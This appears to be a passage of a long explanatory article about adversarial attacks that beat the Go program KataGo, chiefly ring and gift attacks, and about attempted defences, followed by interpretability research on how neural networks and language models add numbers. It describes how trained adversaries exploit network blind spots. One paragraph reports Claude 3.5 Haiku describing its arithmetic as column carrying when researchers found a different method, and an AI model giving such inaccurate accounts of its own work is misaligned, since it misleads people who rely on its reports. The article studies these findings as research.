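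It would also bring very little benefit in ordinary games. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in real doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, he says, a notable case occurs only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are extremely common. He does not expect them to cause trouble, because a few network layers can cover the whole shape.

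If encircling groups appeared in only 0.1% of KataGo's 57 million training games, that would still be about 57,000 games, giving it far more examples than any person has seen. But training improves the average result, and a method that is right in the other 99.9% of games leaves very little error for training to correct.

### Testing the explanation

The forum post that started the discussion had objected that Wu's theory couldn't be the full explanation. KataGo correctly solves simpler life-and-death problems in which some of a group's liberties are on the inside, so it was unclear why the inside of a ring should be different. Wu replied that this supported his view. If KataGo handles inside liberties when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one, the ring must cause the failure.

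He had also checked this by editing positions. In the originals, for example, a black group surrounds a white one and links back to itself. In the edited versions, the white group is still surrounded, but the black stones no longer form a closed loop. KataGo consistently misjudged the originals but judged the edited versions correctly, whether most of the liberties were inside the loop or outside it.

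Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits, opening rings by changing the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or by moving one stone a single space. The score changed by at most a point, and the liberty counts, the safety of every group and the best next moves stayed the same. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the original and edited positions very differently.

They then compared the network's internal activity on the closed and open versions. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed over the entire board, and earlier layers showed nothing similar. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared the original network with a version later trained on ring positions. The difference between closed and open rings was fainter when the ring was safe anyway, and it vanished when they made an equally small edit to a ring that was already open.

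The board size at which the attack starts to work also fits this explanation. The adversary builds rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and it wins only on those boards.

This is strong evidence that a closed ring triggers the error. It is less certain that the error comes from counting liberties repeatedly. Wang and colleagues note that layer 26 may show an effect of the mistake rather than its cause, and they did not find a running total there. In the forum discussion, Haoxing Du, who studied ladders in Leela Zero, mentioned a group that had looked into a question related to liberty counting and had made little progress.

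A simpler mistake would produce many of the same results. Large rings in ordinary games may nearly always be safe, so a network could have learned to treat the shape itself as a sign of safety without counting anything. Varying the ring's length could distinguish the two explanations. If messages circulate around the ring, they complete fewer laps of a longer ring before the network runs out of layers, so the overcount should be smaller for the same number of liberties. There is no obvious reason for length to have this effect if the network only recognises a closed shape.

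Some evidence also suggests that rings are only the worst case of a wider problem. The adversary's earlier strategy worked on large groups that mostly weren't rings, at least when KataGo did not search.

KataGo's global pooling, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes, is a further complication because it carries information across the whole board at once, not only between neighbours. This may not help much with rings, because a summary of the whole board does not indicate which liberties belong to which chain. A later result is harder to reconcile with Wu's theory. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program using a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly, and it also lost to ring attacks.

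Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation that a convolutional network had been given too few examples, even if the details turned out to be wrong. He said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The transformer result makes the convolutional design less convincing as a general cause, but it does not affect the explanation based on rare examples, since any program that learns from its own games will encounter few endangered rings. Wu had some direct support for that explanation. KataGo had recently begun starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from ring positions, and within two months its evaluations of many of them had changed dramatically.

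### Why looking ahead does not rescue the program

A perfect search would solve the problem by finding the capture in advance. Wang and colleagues measured how far ahead the search would have to look. In 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games that an earlier adversary won against a KataGo with far less search, the average was 6.4. The adversary had apparently learned to set deeper traps by training against heavy search.

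If each player has 20 plausible moves at every turn, eight moves allow about 26 billion sequences. That is too many for a program that examines millions of positions, so KataGo relies on its network to pick the few worth examining.

This is where the search goes wrong. Suppose the network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning in every position where the ring is still on the board. The move that saves the ring is then rated no higher than a move that gains two points elsewhere, so the search doesn't favour it. The same network also guides which of the opponent's replies the search explores, and it is unlikely to favour filling the liberties of a group it rates as safe. The search can therefore spend a long time on lines in which nobody attacks the ring, all of which seem to confirm that KataGo is winning. In a ladder the search can follow one line, but here it has to keep choosing the right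 line while the network favours others.

Extra search does work when the trap is shallow enough. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on ten positions where, with 1,600 visits, it had missed its last chance to win against the earlier adversary. It chose a correct move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. The sample is small and drawn only from games KataGo had already lost, so it exaggerates how often this would happen. But a billion visits is around a hundred times what programs use in tournaments against each other, and no realistic improvement in hardware will make that much search routine.

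### What the liberty inputs leave out

KataGo's input marks chains that have one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to count these itself. If the ring is a single chain, the marks must show its liberties falling from three to two to one shortly before its capture. Yet KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until the last move or so. In those games the network had the correct count in its input and still misjudged the ring.

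That is hard to explain by miscounting alone, because the network would have to use its own wrong total instead of an exact one. Perhaps the network is counting how many moves a capture would take. Go players care more about this number than about the number of liberties, and it can be larger, since the attacker may have to protect his own stones before he can safely fill a particular point. Estimating it would help a network trained to predict winners, and the network could make the same mistake with it on a ring.

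The liberty count often comes too late to help. In one of Pelrine's games against the KataGo-based program, the ring was beyond saving at move 189 but still had liberties left, and he took nearly 40 more moves to capture it. If it had four or more liberties at that point, the marks were blank when the game was decided. Extending the marks to ten or twenty liberties would give the network the count, but the count alone doesn't determine whether the ring is lost. The ring is lost only if it can't make two eyes, can't connect to safety, and can't capture part of the surrounding wall before its own liberties run out. Judging this requires comparing the liberties of several groups, checking the weak points in the wall, and working out what happens when both sides play well.

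Code for this would be much harder to write than a ladder reader. It would have to handle real choices by both players and every complication of a capturing race, and would be much closer to a Go program itself.

A programmer would also have to know that she needed such code, which was obvious for ladders but not for rings. Professionals and enthusiasts had played against KataGo and used it to analyse their games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its trouble with rings until they trained a program to look for a way to beat it.

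## Attempts to remove the weakness in Go programs

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. This weakness, the first they found in KataGo, disappeared as soon as they wrote a rule against it. The weakness involving rings of stones has been much harder to remove, although researchers have tried special training games, many more of those games, and different kinds of network.

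### A mistake that a rule could describe

In a typical game, this adversary secures one corner and scatters a few stones through the area that KataGo controls. Human players would agree at the end that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, but the computer rules that KataGo trained under have no such step. Under those rules, an empty point scores only if stones of a single colour surround it, so the scattered stones cancel KataGo's territory unless it captures them. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary also passes, and the game ends with the adversary ahead.

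This is arguably a technicality, since KataGo would have won under the customs human players follow. It was also a shallow mistake. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the adversary's usual search, but it lost 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's full search at every turn.

A fixed rule could stop the attack because the mistake was always a pass, and ordinary code can check when passing is harmless. The rule uses Benson's algorithm to identify provably safe territory, and lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves left outside its own safe territory. This is far more cautious than necessary, but the extra moves usually do little harm to the score, because a stone counts the same as the empty point it fills. The patched program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits, so it lost little strength.

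No rule of this kind would work for rings. KataGo loses a ring by playing a sensible-looking move elsewhere on the board. The move differs from game to game and is a mistake only because the ring is in danger, so code that forbade it would first have to detect the danger.

### Starting training games from ring positions

Most attempts to remove the ring weakness have therefore relied on training. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training an attacker against a frozen copy of each defended program. The table gives the results for ring attacks. The attackers used 600 visits per move, and the last column includes the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from.

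| Defended program | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained on recent networks | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | builds larger rings | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
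| After nine rounds | new, leaves loose stones | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | new, begins by passing | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| | | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | retrained from the original | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022, when he set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written ring positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other configurations. People choose these positions, but the network learns how to play them through self-play, so this is training rather than a hand-coded tool.

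Wu's adversarial training taught KataGo to beat the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues retrained that adversary, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. By December 2023 KataGo had done more than three times as much of this training, but a further round of attack still produced an adversary that won 65% of games.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from that adversary too. Its win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won most of its games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. They started from an earlier adversary, and the extra training took 293 days of computation on a V100, less than 1% of what KataGo's training had used by then. They stopped training before the adversary's results had levelled off.

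The December 2023 network showed some signs of progress. The adversary trained against it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because fewer shapes still worked. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten earlier versions by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to win that way against the network at 512 visits. But when he imitated the larger ring, he won on his third attempt, even with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

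A few tenths of a percent of training is very little practice, but Wu has reason to keep the share low, because most people use KataGo for ordinary games and training on strange positions leaves less time for normal ones.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues tested the effect of much more practice by raising the share of training games played against an attacker to 18%. They began with the mid-2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each round, the program played these games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. Then the attacker trained against the improved program. The attack games made up about a tenth of the training data, because a self-play game supplies moves from both sides and a game against the attacker supplies moves from only one.

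In every round, the program soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker when it used 256 visits, and it could still beat earlier attackers. It rarely reached 100%, which is odd given how badly the attackers otherwise play.

Every attacker still used rings, and mostly varied their size, position and contents. One put a small living group inside the ring, and another put a very large group there. Three of the middle attackers staked out territory and let the program enter it, which led the program to cut off a small group at the territory's edge and close a ring around that group. The seventh and eighth relied on shapes in which the two sides can keep retaking a single stone, and the ninth used a small diamond. A person who can deal with one of these attacks can almost certainly deal with the rest, but each was partly new to the program.

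The ninth attacker, which the program had not yet trained against, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. This attacker may have had an advantage because it had followed the program through every stage of its training, so the researchers also trained two attackers against only the finished program.

One of these attackers leaves many of its own stones a single move from capture while getting the program to build a ring held together by loose links. Each link is a pair of stones facing another pair across a gap. Such links are normally sound, because if the opponent plays into one side of the gap, the other side still connects. Finally, the attacker threatens a link, and the program fills the gap, which removes the ring's last liberty. The program could have saved the ring by capturing any of several of the attacker's exposed stones. The other attacker passes for its first few moves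 and then builds a ring of its own.

Both attackers beat the program easily at 512 visits and almost never at 4,096. This is an improvement, because the original attack still won most games against the undefended KataGo at ten million visits. But it doesn't establish that the program is safe when it searches more, because the ninth attacker wins at that level. Two failed attempts to find such an attack are weak evidence that few exist, because the original adversary made little progress for a few hundred V100 days before it abruptly found a method that worked against heavy search.

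The practice also made the defended program weaker in ordinary games. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it is 107 rating points weaker than the network it started from, with both at 4,096 visits. It is still clearly superhuman, and a developer who cared mainly about robustness might accept the loss.

### A network without convolutions

The third defence tested Wu's idea that convolutional networks misjudge rings because they pass information only between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design originally made for images. The transformer divides the board into two-by-two blocks of points, and in every layer each block can use information directly from every other block. The network had 16 layers and trained only on its own self-play games, none of them from Wu's ring positions.

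The transformer trained for 563 V100 days, about a fortieth of what the mid-2022 KataGo had used. It reached ninth place on a public Go server and won two of three games against professionals, but it lost 78% of its games to a ring attacker at 65,536 visits. The table's figure of 467% for the attacker is misleading, because most of that computation went into training the original adversary years earlier. Adapting that adversary took 409 V100 days, less than the transformer's training. Without adaptation, the original adversary still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

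The attack worked almost as well on a 13 by 13 board as on a full board. This is evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to analyse a ring on a full board, because the network should then do better on small boards, where there is less to take in. The researchers also built a ring on an 11 by 11 board that the network got wrong. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. After they swapped one stone to open the ring, the figure dropped to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program judged the closed ring correctly too.

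This is good evidence that convolutions are not necessary for the mistake. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups that its games never test. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer might do better.

Adding positions by hand can repair a gap that self-play leaves. In its one loss to a professional, the transformer misplayed the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo also got wrong. Wu had corrected KataGo by starting training games from positions in that sequence, and KataGo now begins 14% of its self-play games from positions that ordinary play seldom reaches. The transformer trained without any such positions and developed a similar weakness.

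### Why a repair covers so little

Seeding seems to have worked for the Flying Dagger because the sequence always starts the same way, so a set of positions can cover most of what matters. Wu's first reason why rings are different is that there are so many kinds. A ring may be large or small, with no eye, a small eye or a big one, and its connections may be solid or loose. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be racing against another group outside, and each group may have any number of liberties. These features combine, so the number of distinct situations grows very quickly.

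Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but Go programs handle most of them well. According to Wu, this is because self-play produces enough of them to explore the possibilities. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary races doesn't carry over well enough to make up the difference. The network therefore still misjudges many ring positions, including some that people find simple. An attacker needs to find only one or two of these, and then has little reason to look for others, so Wu thinks it matters little which variant a particular attacker uses.

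The nine rounds fit this account well, since each attacker found another variant after the program had learned the last. A further test also fits it. The ninth attacker won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against. The two programs had practised on different sets of rings but still shared some gaps.

Training has the advantage that a gap takes relatively little compute to close once somebody has found it. Over the nine rounds, training the program took 282 V100 days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

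Nobody knows how many attacks would be enough, so it is unclear whether this is realistic. A round used about 600 V100 days on average, so all the computation that went into KataGo up to May 2024 would be enough for about 70 more rounds. That could be sufficient if there are only dozens of kinds of ring left, but if Wu is right about how they multiply, 70 rounds might make little difference unless the program at some point learned what the variants have in common, which it had not done after nine rounds.

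To get around the computation required, the researchers suggest either finding more efficient ways to generate attacks or changing self-play so that the program trains against a varied population of opponents. The program could also keep learning while someone attacks it. They did not test any of these ideas on rings.

### Mixing the two kinds of layer

Ju and colleagues report a more hopeful result from changing the network. Their design, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks, meant to capture local shapes, with transformer blocks, meant to relate distant parts of the board. On a small board, networks made entirely of transformer blocks were weaker than purely convolutional ones, but the right mixture was stronger than either. For the full board, they compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks.

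Each test game started from a position in one of 24 published games in which the original adversary had built a ring against KataGo. The ring was already on the board, and the network had to play on against the adversary. Over 720 games for each network, the adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

This is a large difference, and nothing in the design is specific to rings. But the test was much easier than those in the table above. The adversary did not train against the new network, so the attack was fixed, and even KataGo's few seeded games had been enough to stop attacks of that kind. The positions came from only 24 games by a single attacker. Both networks were also small and learned from a million games between strong human players, because self-play on the full board would have taken too much computation. The results may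 therefore not carry over to a program of KataGo's strength.

A second measurement is less encouraging. Ju and colleagues had each network predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and calculated the average squared error on the rings. The error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network. If they averaged the error over individual points, as seems likely, a network that predicted 0 everywhere would score 1. On that reading, the convolutional network was confidently wrong about most rings, and the mixed network did only about as well as one that predicted 0 everywhere.

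The earlier ladder result, a rise in accuracy from 59.15% to 80.01%, has a similar limitation. The researchers froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict whether the chased stones would escape. They tested it on 166,500 ladders, half of which succeeded, and counted hesitant answers as wrong. The higher accuracy shows that the mixed network holds more information about ladders, but not that it uses this information to choose moves. Its predictions were also still wrong for about one ladder in five, although a few lines of code can usually settle the question.

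The convolutional network misjudged rings badly even though it had learned only from human games, which counts against the suspicion that self-play causes the weakness. People rarely build large rings either, so the simplest explanation for both cases is that the training games contained too few examples.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that beats the December 2023 KataGo without using rings. They started from an early version of the original adversary, before it had learned the ring attack. The new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, and its training took 6% as much computation as KataGo's. It gets KataGo to give up two stones and get nothing in return.

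KataGo has a stone on the middle of three points in a row, and the other two points are empty. It plays on the left point, which makes a chain of two stones whose only liberty is the right point. The attacker plays there and captures both. KataGo can't immediately retake by playing in the middle and capturing the attacker's single stone, because that would return the board to its position before KataGo played on the left, and the rules forbid repeating a position. By the time KataGo can legally play there, the attacker has used the capture to bring a dead group back to life, which decides the game. KataGo could have avoided this by playing on the right point instead, which would have connected its stones.

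KataGo's network has an input that marks every move the repetition rule forbids, but only for the current position. When KataGo is deciding whether to play on the left, retaking in the middle isn't yet a possible move, so the input doesn't mark it. The mark appears two moves later, once the stones have been captured. To use the rule in time, the network would have to predict the capture and work out that the recapture would repeat the board.

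Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed which version of the repetition rule was in force, so the network had evidently not learned to take the rule into account there. His best guess is that it has generalised too far from normal games, where the same shape appears fairly often through a different order of moves and is harmless. The exact form of the rule almost never affects a result, so little in the network's training would have taught it about the one case in which it does.

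Search fixes this mistake much more easily than the ring mistake. The forbidden recapture is only two or three moves away, and the search soon reaches it because it applies the actual rules at every step. The attacker's results fall sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo with 1 visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. After Wu added some of these positions to the training games, the attacker lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

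### What a hand-coded tool for group safety could decide

The liberty marks and the repetition mark are correct, but neither gives KataGo the conclusion it needs. For rings, a useful tool would have to determine whether a group is safe, or at least whether it needs attention now.

A simple rule could make the program detect a closed ring and capture the stones inside it. In the attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, an amateur can save the ring this way if the capture comes in time. An attacker trained against such a program would presumably get round the rule by putting a living group inside the ring, which no rule could make KataGo capture, as the attacker from the first of the nine rounds did.

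Benson's algorithm gives exact answers, and it handles ring-shaped groups correctly because it works from connections and enclosed regions of any shape. But it certifies only groups that would survive even if their owner never played another move. Suppose a black group encloses four empty points in a row. Any experienced player would call it alive, because if White plays on one of the two middle points, Black takes the other and has two eyes. The algorithm doesn't certify the group, because White could kill it with two moves in succession.

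So a certificate guarantees that a group is safe, but the lack of one indicates very little, because most groups in the middle of a game have none, whether they are healthy or about to die. KataGo receives the algorithm's results as an input and had them in all the ring games it lost.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* describes more ambitious programs, which try to prove that a given group can live whatever the opponent does. They search possible moves with the help of a small neural network, and count a line of play as a success only when it reaches a group that is safe in Benson's sense.

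To keep the search manageable, the solver works out which part of the board each success depended on. Suppose Black attacks and White's reply makes a safe group within an area of ten points. Black's other moves outside that area can't interfere, so the same reply answers them all. The solver can skip hundreds of moves at once and examine only Black's moves inside the area. The combined area for a whole problem is its relevance zone. Older solvers needed a person to mark out such an area beforehand.

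An older method solved 11 of 106 problems from a well-known dictionary of life and death. The first relevance-zone solver solved 68 within five minutes each, and a later version, which reuses patterns it has already proved, solved 83. Five minutes was enough to examine about 200,000 positions, and in the seven problems the study analyses, the later version needed between about 13,000 and 94,000. In one problem it found a correct answer that the book doesn't give.

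The network inside the solver makes bad mistakes. In one problem that depends on a rare kind of sacrifice, it rated a White win as almost certain, although Black can live. The study suggests that such shapes were too uncommon in the training data, which is also the likely reason that KataGo misjudges rings. But the solver accepts only a complete proof, so a wrong estimate could slow the search but not change the result, and the solver kept searching until it found the right answer.

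KataGo lacks this sort of reliability, but the solver would be difficult to use in a real game. It found no answer to 23 of the 106 problems in five minutes, and KataGo may evaluate thousands of positions for a single move. The solver also handles a narrower problem than a player faces, since it can't judge whether a group is worth saving. In one problem it saved the group by giving up two stones and settling for a smaller territory, which the book counts as a failure and which could lose a game.

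Rings might also be especially hard for the solver. It gains its speed from small zones, and gains none when the zone is the whole board. Whether a ring survives can depend on the stones inside it, the wall around it and everything the wall connects to, so the zone could be very large. None of the seven problems analysed in the study involves a ring. The natural test would be to attach a relevance-zone solver to KataGo and train an attacker against the combination, but nobody appears to have done this.

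### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's own networks have also moved towards transformers, and AI Sensei, a service that analyses players' games, switched to them in the summer of 2026. It reports much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. But the service has an interest in describing its product favourably, and its claim about misreadings concerns average performance in the games people play. The results described above give reasons to expect either success or failure on rings, since the pure transformer failed but the mixed network did better in an easier test.

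Nobody seems to have published a test of these new networks against a ring attack. The published evidence on KataGo itself ends with the May 2024 network. KataGo also released larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because they would have had to adapt their software. Later training may have removed the weakness, but nobody has shown that it has.

KataGo lost a well-publicised match in July 2026 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. He received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that Shin had five hours per game, but KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute while he was thinking.

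The reports describe Shin playing very good, ordinary Go, with nothing resembling a ring attack. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger, a sequence that had once troubled KataGo, to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he followed the sequence for more than 50 moves without a mistake and later cut a large central group in two. In the third game he concentrated on territory and avoided fighting.

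The result surprised people who thought the gap had grown much wider. Some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. Shin told The Korea Times that he couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Three games under these conditions can't settle how large the gap is, but they suggest that the best human player still needs a head start. Pelrine, an amateur, had given a KataGo-based program nine stones and won with a ring.

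## Addition: when a network learns the procedure and when it learns shortcuts

Children learn a complete procedure for addition in school, whereas nobody has written one down for judging a ring of Go stones. They add the digits in each column, starting from the right, and carry one to the next column whenever a total reaches ten. Because this procedure is short and always correct, nobody can dispute which answers are wrong. Researchers can also test a network on sums of any length to see whether it follows the procedure or relies on a shortcut that usually gives the same answer.

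### A shortcut that is nearly always right

Suppose a program computes all the digits of a sum at once. To decide whether a column receives a carry, it checks only the three columns to the right and ignores any carry from further right. The table shows what happens when it adds 47,382,615 and 52,617,385.

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | | 4 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
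| Second number | | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| The two digits added | | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Correct incoming carry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut's incoming carry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut's answer | | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The units add up to 10, so a 1 carries into the next column. Every other column adds up to 9, so the carry turns each one into a 10 and continues all the way to the front. The shortcut tracks the carry for only three columns, so it gives 99,990,000 instead of 100,000,000. Changing the last digit of the second number from 5 to 4 would change every digit of the correct answer, making it 99,999,999.

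The shortcut gets about 99.8% of random eight-digit sums right, and about 98% of random fifty-digit sums. It fails only when three columns in a row each add up to 9 and a carry reaches them from the right. This is rare, because two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten. But someone who knows how the shortcut works can choose sums that it always gets wrong. As with rings in Go, the shortcut makes so few errors on ordinary examples that training has very little to correct.

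Language models are networks trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token may be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. They have a further difficulty with addition because they write their answers from left to right. In the sum above, a model that answers straight away has to work out the carry across all eight columns before it can write the first digit.

### An exact method in a small network

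A network can learn an exact method through training, at least for a simpler kind of addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 makes 2.

The networks turn each number into an angle. On a clock with 113 positions, the number $a$ could become the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$, where the whole number $k$ sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. Adding numbers then means adding angles, which the network can do with two identities from school trigonometry:

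$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

It scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is correct.

With $k=1$, the positions on either side of the correct answer score 0.998, so a little noise could lead the network to choose one of them instead. With $k=17$, they score only 0.59. Combining several values of $k$ separates the correct answer more clearly from the others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the original networks used between three and eight values.

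Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing chosen frequencies from the networks' internal activity, and the results confirmed the account. They also tracked how the method developed during training. The networks first memorised the sums they had been given, then gradually developed the exact method alongside the memorised answers. Finally, training removed the memorised answers. The change looked sudden from outside because the network got new sums wrong for a long time before it began getting them right. This delayed improvement is called grokking. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers had been interfering with a general method that was already there.

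Here researchers could identify a general procedure that the network had learned in training, which is the internal evidence that was missing for rings in Go. But the task leaves out what makes long sums hard. A clock with 113 positions allows only 12,769 different sums, none involves a carry, and no number is longer than the ones in training.

More than one kind of network learns this method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image-generating network that had learned modular addition from pictures. But in earlier work that *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reviews, changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits.

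Researchers may fail to find a procedure in a network because they looked for it in the wrong form. Networks learn modular multiplication well, but researchers found many frequencies inside them and no obvious method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they had analysed the network with the mathematics that suits addition. A version suited to multiplication reveals a simple pattern. The network converts each number to a kind of logarithm and adds the logarithms, which is how people once multiplied using printed tables.

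### Rules of thumb inside language models

General language models learn arithmetic incidentally, from text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether these models learn a procedure or memorise answers, and concluded that they do neither. The team studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68 in which every number was a single token.

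They began with activation patching, the method Haoxing Du had used on ladders. They replaced one component's output on 226 − 68 with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. A few components copied the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough to give correct answers.

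Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls within a certain interval. Many of these rules slightly raise the score of 158, and together they usually make it the highest-scoring answer, though no single rule produces it alone. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

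The researchers then switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It generally fell less on other problems. In a more targeted test, they picked out the neurons whose rules applied to one particular problem. In Pythia, a model whose makers published copies from throughout its training, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen rule-following neurons reduced accuracy much less.

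On average, slightly more rules applied when the model got a problem wrong than when it got one right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of relevant rules. But the rules' combined push towards the correct answer was a little weaker when the model was wrong, and a procedure would not fail in this way. The rules also appeared early in Pythia's training and grew gradually, with no sign that a different method came before them or replaced them later.

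There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers could only look for rules that people would recognise, which is how others had missed the method for multiplication. Second, Llama3-8B reads 226 as one token, so it would have to recover the digits before it could add in columns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found something more orderly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced which features led to an answer, then changed those features in the real model to see whether the answer changed.

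For 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once. One estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

This gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, without the model working out a carry. If the estimate is off by more than 5, the answer will be wrong by at least 10, which looks like a carrying mistake. It is also hard to see how the method would extend to long numbers, because the model would have to either estimate a twenty-digit total to within 5 or take further steps for all the digits in the middle. Lindsey and colleagues traced only sums of two-digit numbers.

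The researchers tested the memorised fact with a reference to a paper in volume 36 of a journal. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the paper's year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore uses the same arithmetic in very different settings, which one would not expect if it had memorised the answers.

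Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how people explain addition, and presumably how its training texts do. It is not what the researchers found. (Their method is itself only partly reliable. They say it gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.)

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

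A network might fail at long sums because no setting of its weights can compute them, or because training did not find a setting that does. More training can help only in the second case.

A transformer probably can't solve certain problems in one pass. Its layers run in a fixed order, and each works on all the tokens at once, so the number of sequential steps is the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand. Suppose five numbered cards lie in a row and a list gives a thousand swaps to make. Combining consecutive swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, gives the final order in about ten rounds. A million swaps take about twenty. As the list grows, this method eventually needs more rounds than a network with a fixed number of layers can run, however wide the layers are. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, but theorists doubt that one does.

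A model can overcome this limit by writing out a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and the whole network runs again to produce the next one. If the model writes down the order of the cards after each swap, it needs only enough layers for one swap, because it makes a new pass for each swap. The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal gave a mathematically precise account of what a fixed number of layers rules out and how much written steps add.

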